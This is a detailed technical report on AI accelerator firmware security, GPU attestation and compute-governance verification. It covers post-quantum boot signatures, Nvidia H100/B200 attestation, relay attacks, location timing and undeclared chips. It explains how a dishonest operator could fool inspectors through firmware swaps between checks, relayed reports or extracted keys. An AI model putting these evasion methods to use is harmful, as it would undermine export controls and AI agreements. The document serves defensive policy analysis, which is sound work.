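Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their own move to post-quantum cryptography (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). It warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta. Ahead of a January 1 deadline in CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems, the agency also wants systems that can change algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster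 move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Eight companies, including the accelerator designers Google and Amazon, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Nvidia and AMD were not among them, though this does not show that they oppose it. The statement covers the adoption of NIST's algorithms in general and contains no commitment about the root of trust in any chip.

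### What can change on chips already installed

An operator with thousands of accelerators has some options short of replacing them. How much each option helps depends on where the accelerator makes its first firmware check.

| Part | Can it change after installation? | What a change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Startup code in read-only memory | Normally no | A new algorithm for the first check needs a new chip |
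| Key hash in fuses | Only if the chip has spare keys or unused fuses | Replaces a leaked key, but not a broken algorithm |
| Later firmware | Yes, through an update | Can require a post-quantum signature on future updates |
| Firmware of a separate root-of-trust chip | Often | Can check the accelerator's image before it starts |
| Operator's list of approved hashes | Yes | Can reject an image even if its signature is valid |

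Updating the later firmware is the easiest of these. Suppose an accelerator's read-only code accepts only an elliptic-curve signature. The manufacturer can release an update, signed that way, that requires all further updates to carry an ML-DSA signature as well. This blocks an attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures but has to use the normal update route.

The update does not help if the attacker can write directly to the flash chip. At the next start, the read-only code runs first, verifies the elliptic-curve signature on the attacker's image, and runs the image without an ML-DSA check. The flash lock therefore becomes much more important once the elliptic-curve algorithm is weak, but someone with physical access may be able to bypass the lock.

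A separate root-of-trust chip can close part of this gap. If the chip controls the accelerator's reset line and can read the accelerator's flash, it can verify a post-quantum signature on the firmware image, or compare the image's hash with an approved list, before letting the accelerator start. Manufacturers can add this check to existing boards only if the chip already has the right connections and enough memory. The chip's own read-only code may also depend on the old algorithm, in which case an attacker could start by forging firmware for the chip.

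For new orders, buyers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for a first signature check that accepts LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA, with at least one spare key. They should also ask whether the post-quantum check is turned on when the accelerator ships. If a chip supports both kinds of signature but still accepts an elliptic-curve signature alone, an attacker only has to forge the elliptic-curve one.

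## What does an AI accelerator's attestation report prove?

A valid report from a current Nvidia data-center GPU proves that a genuine Nvidia chip recently answered the verifier's request, and that its firmware matched Nvidia's reference values. It also shows whether the chip was in its protected mode. It does not show which AI model was on the chip, how long that model ran or who used it. The report alone cannot prove that the chip is in a particular server, so the server's processor must also supply evidence.

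Most public detail concerns two Nvidia GPUs, the Hopper-generation H100 and the later Blackwell-generation B200. Both have a confidential computing mode, which extends a processor's TEE to the GPU. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as the TDX machine in NIST's IR 8320E prototype.

### From the factory to the verdict

The fullest outside account comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which first appeared as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how the H100 works from open driver code, patents and intercepted messages. Attestation runs as follows:

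1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses in the chip. It issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the device identity key to Nvidia's root certificate.
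4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board).
6. The verifier checks the report's signature and nonce.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those two versions and compares them with the measurements.
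8. If everything matches, the verifier reports success. The user can then put the GPU in its "ready" state, which allows workloads to run.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise send a false chain with a matching root.

Outdated firmware can pass step 7 because the verifier looks up reference values for whichever version is listed in the report. An IETF page shows that in April 2025 Nvidia's service still listed values for driver 535.104.05, although Gu and colleagues were already testing releases 550 and 570. A relying party worried about known flaws should therefore set a minimum version and also check for a separate warning, described in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, that appears when Nvidia has put a certificate on hold.

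The name "driver" measurements is confusing, and a developer asked on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* They probably cover the GPU firmware that ships with each driver release, because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, where the driver runs. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's attestation.

### SPDM, the protocol for the exchange

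The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages that carry this evidence. One side, the requester, asks questions and the device answers them. Nvidia (2025) lists the commands that its network devices support, which show how an exchange works:

- GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which version, features and algorithms the two sides will use.
- GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE fetch hashes of the device's certificate chains and then a chain itself.
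- CHALLENGE makes the device sign a nonce, which proves that it holds the private key.
- GET_MEASUREMENTS returns the measurements.

These devices sign with elliptic-curve keys, so their reports face the same long-term threat as elliptic-curve firmware signatures.

SPDM can also set up an encrypted session. On the H100, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Host software can see the encrypted messages but does not have the keys.

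### DICE, or identity from measured code

A device that uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) calculates its keys from the code it starts. It begins with a secret in the chip and mixes in the measurement of each new layer of firmware:

**next secret = KDF(current secret, measurement of the next code)**

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns one secret into another. Each layer has to erase or lock its own secret before the next layer runs.

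Suppose firmware version 5 produces attestation key A. An attacker alters one byte of the firmware, so the measurement changes and the chip derives key B instead. The altered firmware cannot sign with key A because it never receives the secret needed to derive that key. The chip may issue a valid certificate for key B, but the certificate identifies the altered firmware. Nvidia's verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

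DICE also helps after a leak. If a flaw in version 5 of a firmware layer exposes that layer's secret, version 6 will have a different one, which the attacker can't calculate without the original secret in the chip. A firmware update can't fix a leak of that original secret.

The H100 derives its attestation key in this way, from a fused secret and firmware measurements. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor is another example. It receives one certificate at the factory and generates others each time it starts, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A customer can add its own certificate chains to BlueField-3 but not, according to Nvidia (2026), to Nvidia's external root-of-trust chips, which support only certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root.

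### Where the comparison with a TPM fails

The GPU's report serves much the same purpose as a TPM quote, but the two differ in who measures the firmware and who decides what the firmware should be.

| Step | TPM in a server | Nvidia H100 | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Endorsement key, certified by the TPM's maker | Device identity key, certified by Nvidia | The GPU's maker also writes the firmware under test |
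| Signing | Attestation key created in the TPM | Attestation key derived from a fused secret and measurements | A firmware change can change the GPU's key |
| Measurement | The host's firmware measures, and the TPM stores the result | The GPU measures its own firmware | No separate chip records the result |
| Record | Combined registers and an event log | 64 separate records | The verifier has no log to replay |
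| Freshness | Nonce in the quote | Nonce in the report | It holds |
| Reference values | From manufacturers, resellers or the owner | From Nvidia | The owner cannot easily calculate its own |
| Revocation | Depends on the verifier and the certificate authority | Nvidia's online service | A full check needs a current answer from Nvidia |
| Verdict | The operator's choice of verifier | Nvidia's service or a local verifier | Even a local verifier needs Nvidia's data |

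Nvidia therefore makes the chip, signs its firmware, certifies its keys and publishes the values that count as correct. Someone who trusts Nvidia but not the operator can still learn a lot from the report. A government that does not trust Nvidia, or fears that another government could pressure the company, still has to rely on Nvidia for most of these steps.

### Matching the GPU to the server

A genuine report, like a TPM quote, can come from the wrong machine. An operator with malicious firmware on one server's GPU could forward the verifier's nonce to an unaltered GPU in another server and return that GPU's report.

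Composite attestation combines evidence from the processor and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected computing clusters, describes the processor as the trust anchor in this arrangement. Collecting both reports does not by itself stop the substitution, because a matching nonce shows only that both devices answered the same request. Server B's processor can produce a genuine quote with the same nonce as server A's GPU.

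The verifier also needs to know that the GPU that signed the report is the one the virtual machine is using. Software in the virtual machine can check this when it sets up its encrypted session with the GPU. It can then tie the result to the processor's quote, which in TDX has 64 bytes for data of the software's choice. One possible value is:

**report data = H(nonce || GPU report || virtual machine's public key)**

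With SHA-512, the hash fills the 64 bytes exactly. The verifier can now confirm that this virtual machine received this GPU report. The verifier still relies on the virtual machine's software to reject a GPU in another server, so it must also check that software's measurement. The binding also fails if an attacker has physically extracted the processor's signing key and can forge any quote.

Intel (2026) offers composite attestation through Intel Trust Authority, the service that NIST used in IR 8320E. Intel checks the TDX quote, sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, and puts both results in one token. Each company therefore verifies its own product. An outage at Nvidia's service also stops Intel from issuing tokens. Intel supports a local GPU verifier, which reduces this dependence but still needs reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

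Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia staff have proposed a common format for the combined result on Microsoft Azure. It appears in an internet draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The token can state whether all its components "are provably bound to each other", with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". This is the right property to report, but the field is optional and the draft does not define how a verifier should establish its value.

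The draft's assumptions also limit its use for large models. It assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. But when a model is split across eight GPUs, they normally have to exchange data over those links.

A relying party should check more than a token's overall status. The sample token's overall status is "affirming", although the processor's firmware is listed as "OutOfDate" with two security advisories. The verifier also had no reference values for two parts of the GPU evidence, the fuses and some of the firmware. The sample's values are only illustrative, but a real policy should specify whether such a result is acceptable.

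*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking a virtual machine's evidence to the physical host's TPM, so that a verifier can tell whether both came from the same chassis in a trusted data center. The paper proves in a formal model that the design resists malicious host software. The design relies on the infrastructure provider as a second source of trust, so it suits a cloud customer better than an inspector investigating that provider.

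### A server with eight GPUs and four switches

Suppose a company runs a model with 400 GB of weights on a server with eight H100s, 50 GB on each. Four NVSwitch chips carry the traffic between them. The server uses Protected PCIe, the H100's mode for multi-GPU work, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs. A complete check needs 13 reports:

| Device | Reports needed | What a missing report could hide |
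|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | 1 | Which software checked the GPUs and holds the keys |
| GPUs | 8 | Firmware that steals 50 GB of weights or falsifies results |
| NVSwitches | 4 | Firmware that reads or changes traffic between GPUs |
| BMC, network cards and drives | 0 | Nothing the design relies on; it treats these parts as untrusted |

The virtual machine's report matters most. Without it, an outside verifier cannot tell whether the software that collected the other 12 reports was honest.

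The switches are easy to overlook because they don't store the model, but each H100 connects to all four of them, so one switch may carry about a quarter of the traffic from every GPU. In training, that traffic includes the updates to the model. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that an attacker with physical access could also compromise data on these links, though equipment for reading them may be hard to obtain.

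Nvidia's own tool checks the GPUs first and then the switches. In Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, it sends one nonce to all eight GPUs and a different one to the four switches. The tool then checks that the devices are connected as expected before it sets the GPUs to ready, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*.

This last check can reveal that a genuine switch report came from another server. The newest version of Nvidia's token can list the identifiers of each GPU's connections to the switches, which a verifier can compare with the switches' own reports. Intel's format takes a list of up to eight GPUs, so an operator who uses it for an H100 server would need to check the switches separately.

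Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic. A malicious switch could still block messages, but it should not be able to read them or change them unnoticed, so a missing attestation report from the switch would matter less.

### Whole racks and direct links

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that operates as one system. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts the connections across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and all NVLink switches. It entered production in 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

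The rack has 108 devices to check, counting only its GPUs and processors. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing for a harmless reason, such as a missing reference value, an all-or-nothing policy would reject about 10% of healthy racks. Operators will need a way to isolate one failed device without treating the whole rack as compromised or ignoring the failure.

In an H100 server, Intel or AMD provides the attestation evidence for the processor, and Nvidia provides it for the GPU. Nvidia also designs the Vera processor, so in a Vera Rubin rack it could provide the evidence for both. This may make the two parts easier to bind together, but it puts even more trust in one company.

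The binding was still difficult in June 2026. In a conference talk that month, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, listed relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still had to solve together. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

Another change, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. At present, the virtual machine encrypts data in software and leaves it in an unprotected staging buffer, from which the GPU collects and decrypts it. TDISP relies on SPDM to check the GPU and on another standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), to protect the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU.

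TDISP would also make binding simpler, because the device that passes the check is the one at the other end of the protected link. However, Intel's version requires the virtual machine to include the GPU in its trusted computing base. Malicious GPU firmware that passed the check could then reach data in the virtual machine's own memory.

Support for TDISP is incomplete. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication, with more planned. A GPU can't use TDISP alone, so a buyer should ask which combinations of driver, processor and operating system versions support it.

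### What outside researchers could examine

Gu and colleagues could read Nvidia's open kernel drivers, record the messages the drivers sent, and extract the certificates and attestation report. They could not read the firmware inside the GPU or the closed part of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, so they had to infer part of how the chip creates its report. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different processors on the GPU as the one that creates the report. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but a reviewer would need to know which firmware to inspect.

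To test how much of the GPU a hostile host could still see, one experiment read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. This is strong evidence that confidential mode blocks most access, but nobody outside Nvidia can say what all the remaining locations do.

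The team also examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Command contents were encrypted, but some of the information used to queue commands was not. A hostile host could see when commands ran and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Transfer times could also reveal the size of some transfers. The team reached no conclusion about CUDA, which handles model weights and user data, because its code is closed. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

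Its tests used one H100 at a time because the test server did not support several GPUs in confidential mode. The results therefore do not show whether an eight-GPU server resists the same attacks.

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested H100s with TDX on Google Cloud. The main attestation steps worked, and CENSUS could recalculate some of the virtual machine's measurements from a public Ubuntu image, but it could not independently verify the firmware at the base of the chain. CENSUS also found that the GPU's report does not record the ready state, so a verifier can learn that a GPU passed its checks but not whether anyone has allowed it to run work.

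Neither study found a way to forge a report from a genuine GPU. That is reassuring, but because the firmware is closed, this kind of testing could miss a flaw in the code that takes the measurements.

### What protection costs

Operators would turn off the protected mode if it greatly slowed AI workloads. Asad and Grunseid, who both work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200s (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

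| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Large model answering requests on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with short answers | About 14% |
| Small model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Larger model on one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU. Encryption raises the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A program that sends 185 commands for each step of its output therefore takes about 2.2 milliseconds longer per step (185 × 12 microseconds). In one test, this made each step 50% longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending the commands together.

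The formula is only a rough guide. In a synthetic test with 181 separate commands, the extra time averaged nearly 21 microseconds per command. When the program grouped all the commands, the total slowdown fell to 4%.

Better software can't remove all of the slowdown in training, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Encryption reduced the speed of their links by 10–18%. If a cluster of 10,000 GPUs also lost 10–13% of its training speed, the operator would need roughly 1,100 to 1,500 more GPUs to finish in the same time. They would be a large expense for a company training its own model, which gains nothing from hiding the run from itself.

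Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which a large training run also needs, or how long attestation takes. The losses in the table come from encryption, so a verifier that only needs to check which firmware a GPU is running might avoid most of them. Nertney and Gilson describe work on out-of-band attestation, in which a GPU reports through a separate management connection. For checking firmware across a large training cluster, this looks more practical than asking every operator to encrypt everything.

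### AMD, Google and AWS

AMD's SEV-SNP lets an outside party attest a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server processor. It can supply the processor's part of the evidence for a server with Nvidia GPUs, as *C8s* describes. But an SEV-SNP report does not contain measurements of the firmware in AMD's own Instinct accelerators.

Google rents out both Nvidia GPUs and its own TPUs. Google Cloud has an interface that accepts attestation evidence from servers with eight Nvidia Hopper GPUs and four switches. Customers can use Nvidia's evidence through this interface, but that evidence does not cover TPUs.

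AWS's Nitro system can sign a statement about the software a customer's virtual machine started with. The customer can use this statement to decide whether to release a key. It doesn't cover the firmware in a Trainium accelerator, so the customer still has to trust AWS for that.

A customer who needs evidence from an Instinct, TPU or Trainium chip should ask whether the chip signs its own measurements and whether an outsider can check them. The vendor would also have to provide reference values.

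### Which model, for how long and for whom

The current version of Nvidia's token has 31 fields for each GPU, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field identifies an AI model or a user, or records how much work the GPU has done.

A verifier needs evidence from the virtual machine to establish which model is running. The measured software there could hash the model file and refuse to load it if the hash doesn't match the expected value. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, which describes a system for running AI models in TDX virtual machines, lists model validation as a separate step from GPU attestation.

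Attestation reports also don't show what a GPU did between them. Suppose a GPU returns valid reports at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. In between, it could have been idle, processed customers' queries or trained a new model. The operator could also have restarted it with different firmware at 10 a.m. and restored the approved version before 5 p.m. More frequent checks would make the switch harder to hide, but would still not show how much computation the GPU had done.

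Confidential mode can make an inspector's job harder because it hides the workload from the host and turns off the tools that normally record what a GPU is running. An inspector with full access to the host might see that all eight GPUs were genuine, up to date and busy, but still be unable to tell a permitted chatbot from a prohibited training run. To tell them apart, the inspector would need approved software inside the virtual machine to record the work and sign the record.

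## Do these methods work when the machine's operator may be the adversary?

These methods work only partly. As long as the signing keys stay inside the chips, attestation can show an outside inspector that an accelerator is genuine and which firmware it started with, even if the operator is dishonest. Signal timing can also show roughly where the accelerator is. Current attestation reports from accelerators do not show what a chip computed, and checking declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones.

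### When the owner is the suspect

NIST wrote its firmware guidance for organizations that want to defend their own machines. Regenscheid addresses manufacturers and administrators, who all want the machine to work as intended, and the typical attacker is an outsider who has broken in.

An inspector checking compliance with an export rule or an AI agreement has to treat the operator as a possible adversary. The operator controls the building, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes with each machine. It may want to train a prohibited model or resell chips to a prohibited buyer while still producing evidence of compliance. Under SP 800-193, an update is authorized once the owner or its administrator permits it, so the change an inspector most needs to catch could be an authorized one.

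| Document | Assumption about physical access | Assumption about the owner's authority |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-147 (2011) | Nobody replaces the flash chip or alters the PC before delivery | The owner's administrators manage updates honestly |
| SP 800-193 (2017 draft) | Other measures keep attackers away from the machine | The owner approves updates and sets the recovery policy |
| NIAP's platform profile | The hardware was sound on delivery | Administrators are trustworthy |
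| IR 7904, on location tags | The server stays where its tag puts it | The organization writes the tag correctly |
| IR 8320E, on protected AI models | The processor keeps its keys safe | The cloud provider may be hostile, but the customer sets the policy |
| SP 800-239 (2026 draft) | A related project will cover the site and building | The same project will cover staff |

Confidential computing, the subject of IR 8320E, comes closest to what an inspector needs because it treats the provider's software as untrusted. But an inspector who loses confidence in an operator can't switch to another one, as a cloud customer can, because the inspector has to deal with whichever operator has the chips.

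The AI data center draft is less helpful because Guo and Tomlinson leave out the building, the staff and the supply chain, where an operator has its greatest advantages over an inspector.

### Ten thousand reports, then 30 days

Suppose an agreement lets a company use 10,000 declared accelerators to answer customers' requests, but not to train a new frontier model. Each accelerator sends the inspector a valid attestation report when it starts, then runs for 30 days without sending another.

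| Question | What the reports establish | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | 10,000 different keys, all certified by the vendor, signed the reports | Whether every key is still inside its original chip |
| Which firmware runs? | Every chip started with an approved version | Whether any chip later restarted with another version |
| Where is it? | Nothing, unless the inspector timed the replies | Where the chip went after the report |
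| What did it compute? | Nothing | 7.2 million accelerator-hours of work |
| Are there undeclared chips? | Nothing | Whether the company has ten more or another 10,000 |

### Genuine chips and approved firmware

When the operator may be the adversary, attestation works best for checking a machine's identity and firmware, because those checks rely on keys that the operator does not have. The inspector still has to set its own minimum firmware version and rule out reports relayed from other machines.

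The reports in the example cover only startup, so the inspector could also challenge each accelerator once at its own random moment during the month. Suppose the operator runs altered firmware on 100 chips for one day. Each chip has a 29 in 30 chance of not being challenged that day, so the chance that none of them is challenged is (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3%. The deadline for replying has to be shorter than the time a chip needs to restart, or the operator could put the approved firmware back before answering.

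A dishonest operator could also leave the challenge unanswered and blame a hardware fault. Faults are common in large data centers, so the excuse would often be plausible. An agreement therefore needs a rule for unanswered challenges, such as requiring the operator to hand over any accelerator it reports as broken.

These methods depend on the attestation keys staying inside the hardware where the manufacturer put them. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that extracted these keys from server processors. The stolen keys would let an operator sign convincing reports for a machine that lacked the reported protections. Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access fall outside the threat model for these products.

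That position is reasonable for many cloud customers, whose providers have little to gain from attacking their own servers. It helps an inspector much less, because an operator with something to hide has a motive and unlimited access. A verifier might notice the same key in use in two places at once, but not if the operator kept the original chip switched off.

### Where the chip is

NIST's location tags record what an administrator entered, so an inspector needs a method that measures location. The main proposal is to time a reply. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t limits how far away the chip can be:

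**distance ≤ c × t / 2**

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

The time the chip takes to sign increases the maximum distance it could be from the verifier. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 450 kilometers farther away, unless the verifier knows the signing time and can subtract it.

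Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, uses this kind of delay together with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across town, or always to tell which side of the border between Singapore and Malaysia a chip is on.

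Timing checks also fail if the operator has extracted the chip's key, because a computer in Singapore could use the key to answer promptly while the accelerator was in Shanghai.

Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. A company in a restricted country can rent an accelerator in a permitted one and use it over the internet. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A location check would pass every accelerator in a Malaysian data center, whoever was renting it.

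### What the chip computed

The 30 unobserved days leave room for a large training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If the 10,000 accelerators in the example were H100s running at 40% of that speed, they would perform:

**10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ operations**

That is the threshold above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The company in the example could therefore train a model of that size without contradicting any of its 10,000 reports.

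*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training after the fact. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and saved copies of the model. An inspector could then check whether the stored hashes fit the record, and repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match.

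The inspector could repeat only a sample of the computation. Suppose the record divides the 30 days into 720 one-hour segments, and the operator has falsified 36 of them to hide other work. If the inspector repeats 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is about 96%. This would still take a twelfth of the original computation, which is a lot for a cluster of this size.

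Accelerators may add numbers in a different order each time, so repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same weights. The inspector has to accept small differences without leaving room for a hidden change. The inspector also needs a computer that both sides trust, and the operator has to let that computer process the operator's data and model, which may be the operator's most valuable secrets.

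A record covers only the work the operator admits to. If it lists 400 busy hours and 320 idle ones, the inspector has to confirm that the accelerators were idle for those 320 hours. Tamper-resistant power meters or activity counters could help, because an accelerator training a model uses much more power than an idle one.

Another approach is to restrict what the accelerators can do. Training a large model usually requires moving a lot of data between servers, while answering customers' requests often requires much less. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of accelerators, or monitor the traffic with their own equipment. This would make a large training run slower and easier to notice, though developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

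### Chips that nobody declared

An undeclared accelerator sends no reports, so attestation cannot find it. Inspecting the declared ones doesn't reveal it either. If the company had a second set of 10,000 accelerators in another building, the first set could still pass every test.

Smuggling makes this a practical concern. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls has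 very limited resources for tracing such chips across many countries and companies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

The most direct way to look for missing chips is to compare production with declarations. Suppose manufacturers' records show a million accelerators, and operators have declared 940,000 and can prove they scrapped another 30,000. The remaining 30,000 are missing. Inspectors then know how many chips to look for, but not where they are. This method works only if the factory records are accurate, and a state that makes its own accelerators could leave some out of them.

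Electricity use can also help reveal undeclared accelerators. Ten thousand H100s in standard eight-GPU servers draw about 13 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A load that large is hard to hide from a utility company, and the cooling equipment may be visible from outside. But 100 accelerators need only about 130 kilowatts, which a factory or a large office building could easily conceal. These methods are better suited to finding an undeclared training cluster than a few missing servers. Whistleblowers and the right to inspect undeclared sites would matter more for small numbers.

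### Who controls the check

The operator and the vendor control different parts of the process, and either could misuse its part. The table describes an accelerator whose vendor signs the firmware and runs the verification service, as Nvidia does.

| Function | Who controls it | What a dishonest operator could do | What a rival state might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The vendor signs them and the operator installs them | Keep an old version with a useful flaw | The vendor signs firmware that spies for its government |
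| Recovery | The vendor signs the image and the operator sets the policy | Damage the firmware to bring back an old version | The recovery image contains a backdoor |
| Reference values | The vendor | Little, if the inspector gets them directly | The vendor lists malicious firmware as approved |
| Verification service | The vendor | Block the connection | The vendor rejects honest chips or turns the service off |
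| Location service | The vendor | Withhold data or disconnect the chip | The vendor shares a map of the state's data centers |

Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service, and Martin reports that it is also available as an open-source project. Customers can read the published code to see what the software collects, but they can't use it to verify what Nvidia does with the data afterward. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records feed into Commerce Department audits.

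This arrangement suits the US government, which wants to enforce its own export rules and has legal power over Nvidia. China would have good reason to reject it as the basis for an agreement between the two countries, because the data would go to a company that the US can compel. China has already shown distrust of Nvidia. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

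The US also has reason for caution, because Nvidia earns money from the customers it monitors. Government audits and independent site visits would reduce that conflict of interest.

Two states could each run their own verifier, so neither would have to trust the other's. Both verifiers would receive the same signed reports and compare them with the same published reference values. If the vendor also released its source code and exact build instructions, each state could compile the firmware itself and confirm that the hash matched.

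But the states would still have to trust the chip. A manufacturer could keep copies of the private keys or hide a circuit that reports false measurements. The states could choose finished chips at random and have their own laboratories take them apart, though the laboratories could still miss a small hardware trojan.

### Designs that go beyond attestation

Researchers have proposed hardware that would limit an accelerator's use as well as report its state. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales et al., 2024) examines two such designs. Under "offline licensing", an accelerator works only with a signed license that runs out after a set amount of use. An operator who smuggled it abroad could not renew the license. Under "fixed set", an accelerator can exchange data at high speed only with a small preset group of other accelerators. That would stop a buyer from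 joining many legally exported chips into one large training cluster.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a CNAS report, found that many AI chips already had much of the functionality needed for such controls. It also concluded that the existing security features would need to be considerably stronger to withstand operators who try to defeat them. The key extractions published the following year support that conclusion.

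*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and proposes pairing the accelerator with a separate processor that can examine the instructions and data passing through, with both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties to an agreement could load rules into this processor, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and update them later. In principle, an inspector could use this design to find out what a chip computed without seeing the model. The design requires new hardware, so it would not help with accelerators already in data centers.

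In a later RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. An operator who extracted a chip's key would still have to get past the other layers. They also note that some of the necessary technology has yet to be built or tested under attack.

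### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

Governments and companies have so far concentrated on location, the easiest of these properties to add to existing chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to prohibited destinations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options:

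- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a US company that it still controls the chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce chooses

A timed reply gives evidence from the chip itself, while a company's certification depends on the company's honesty. The Commerce Department could satisfy the bill without adding any technology to an accelerator.

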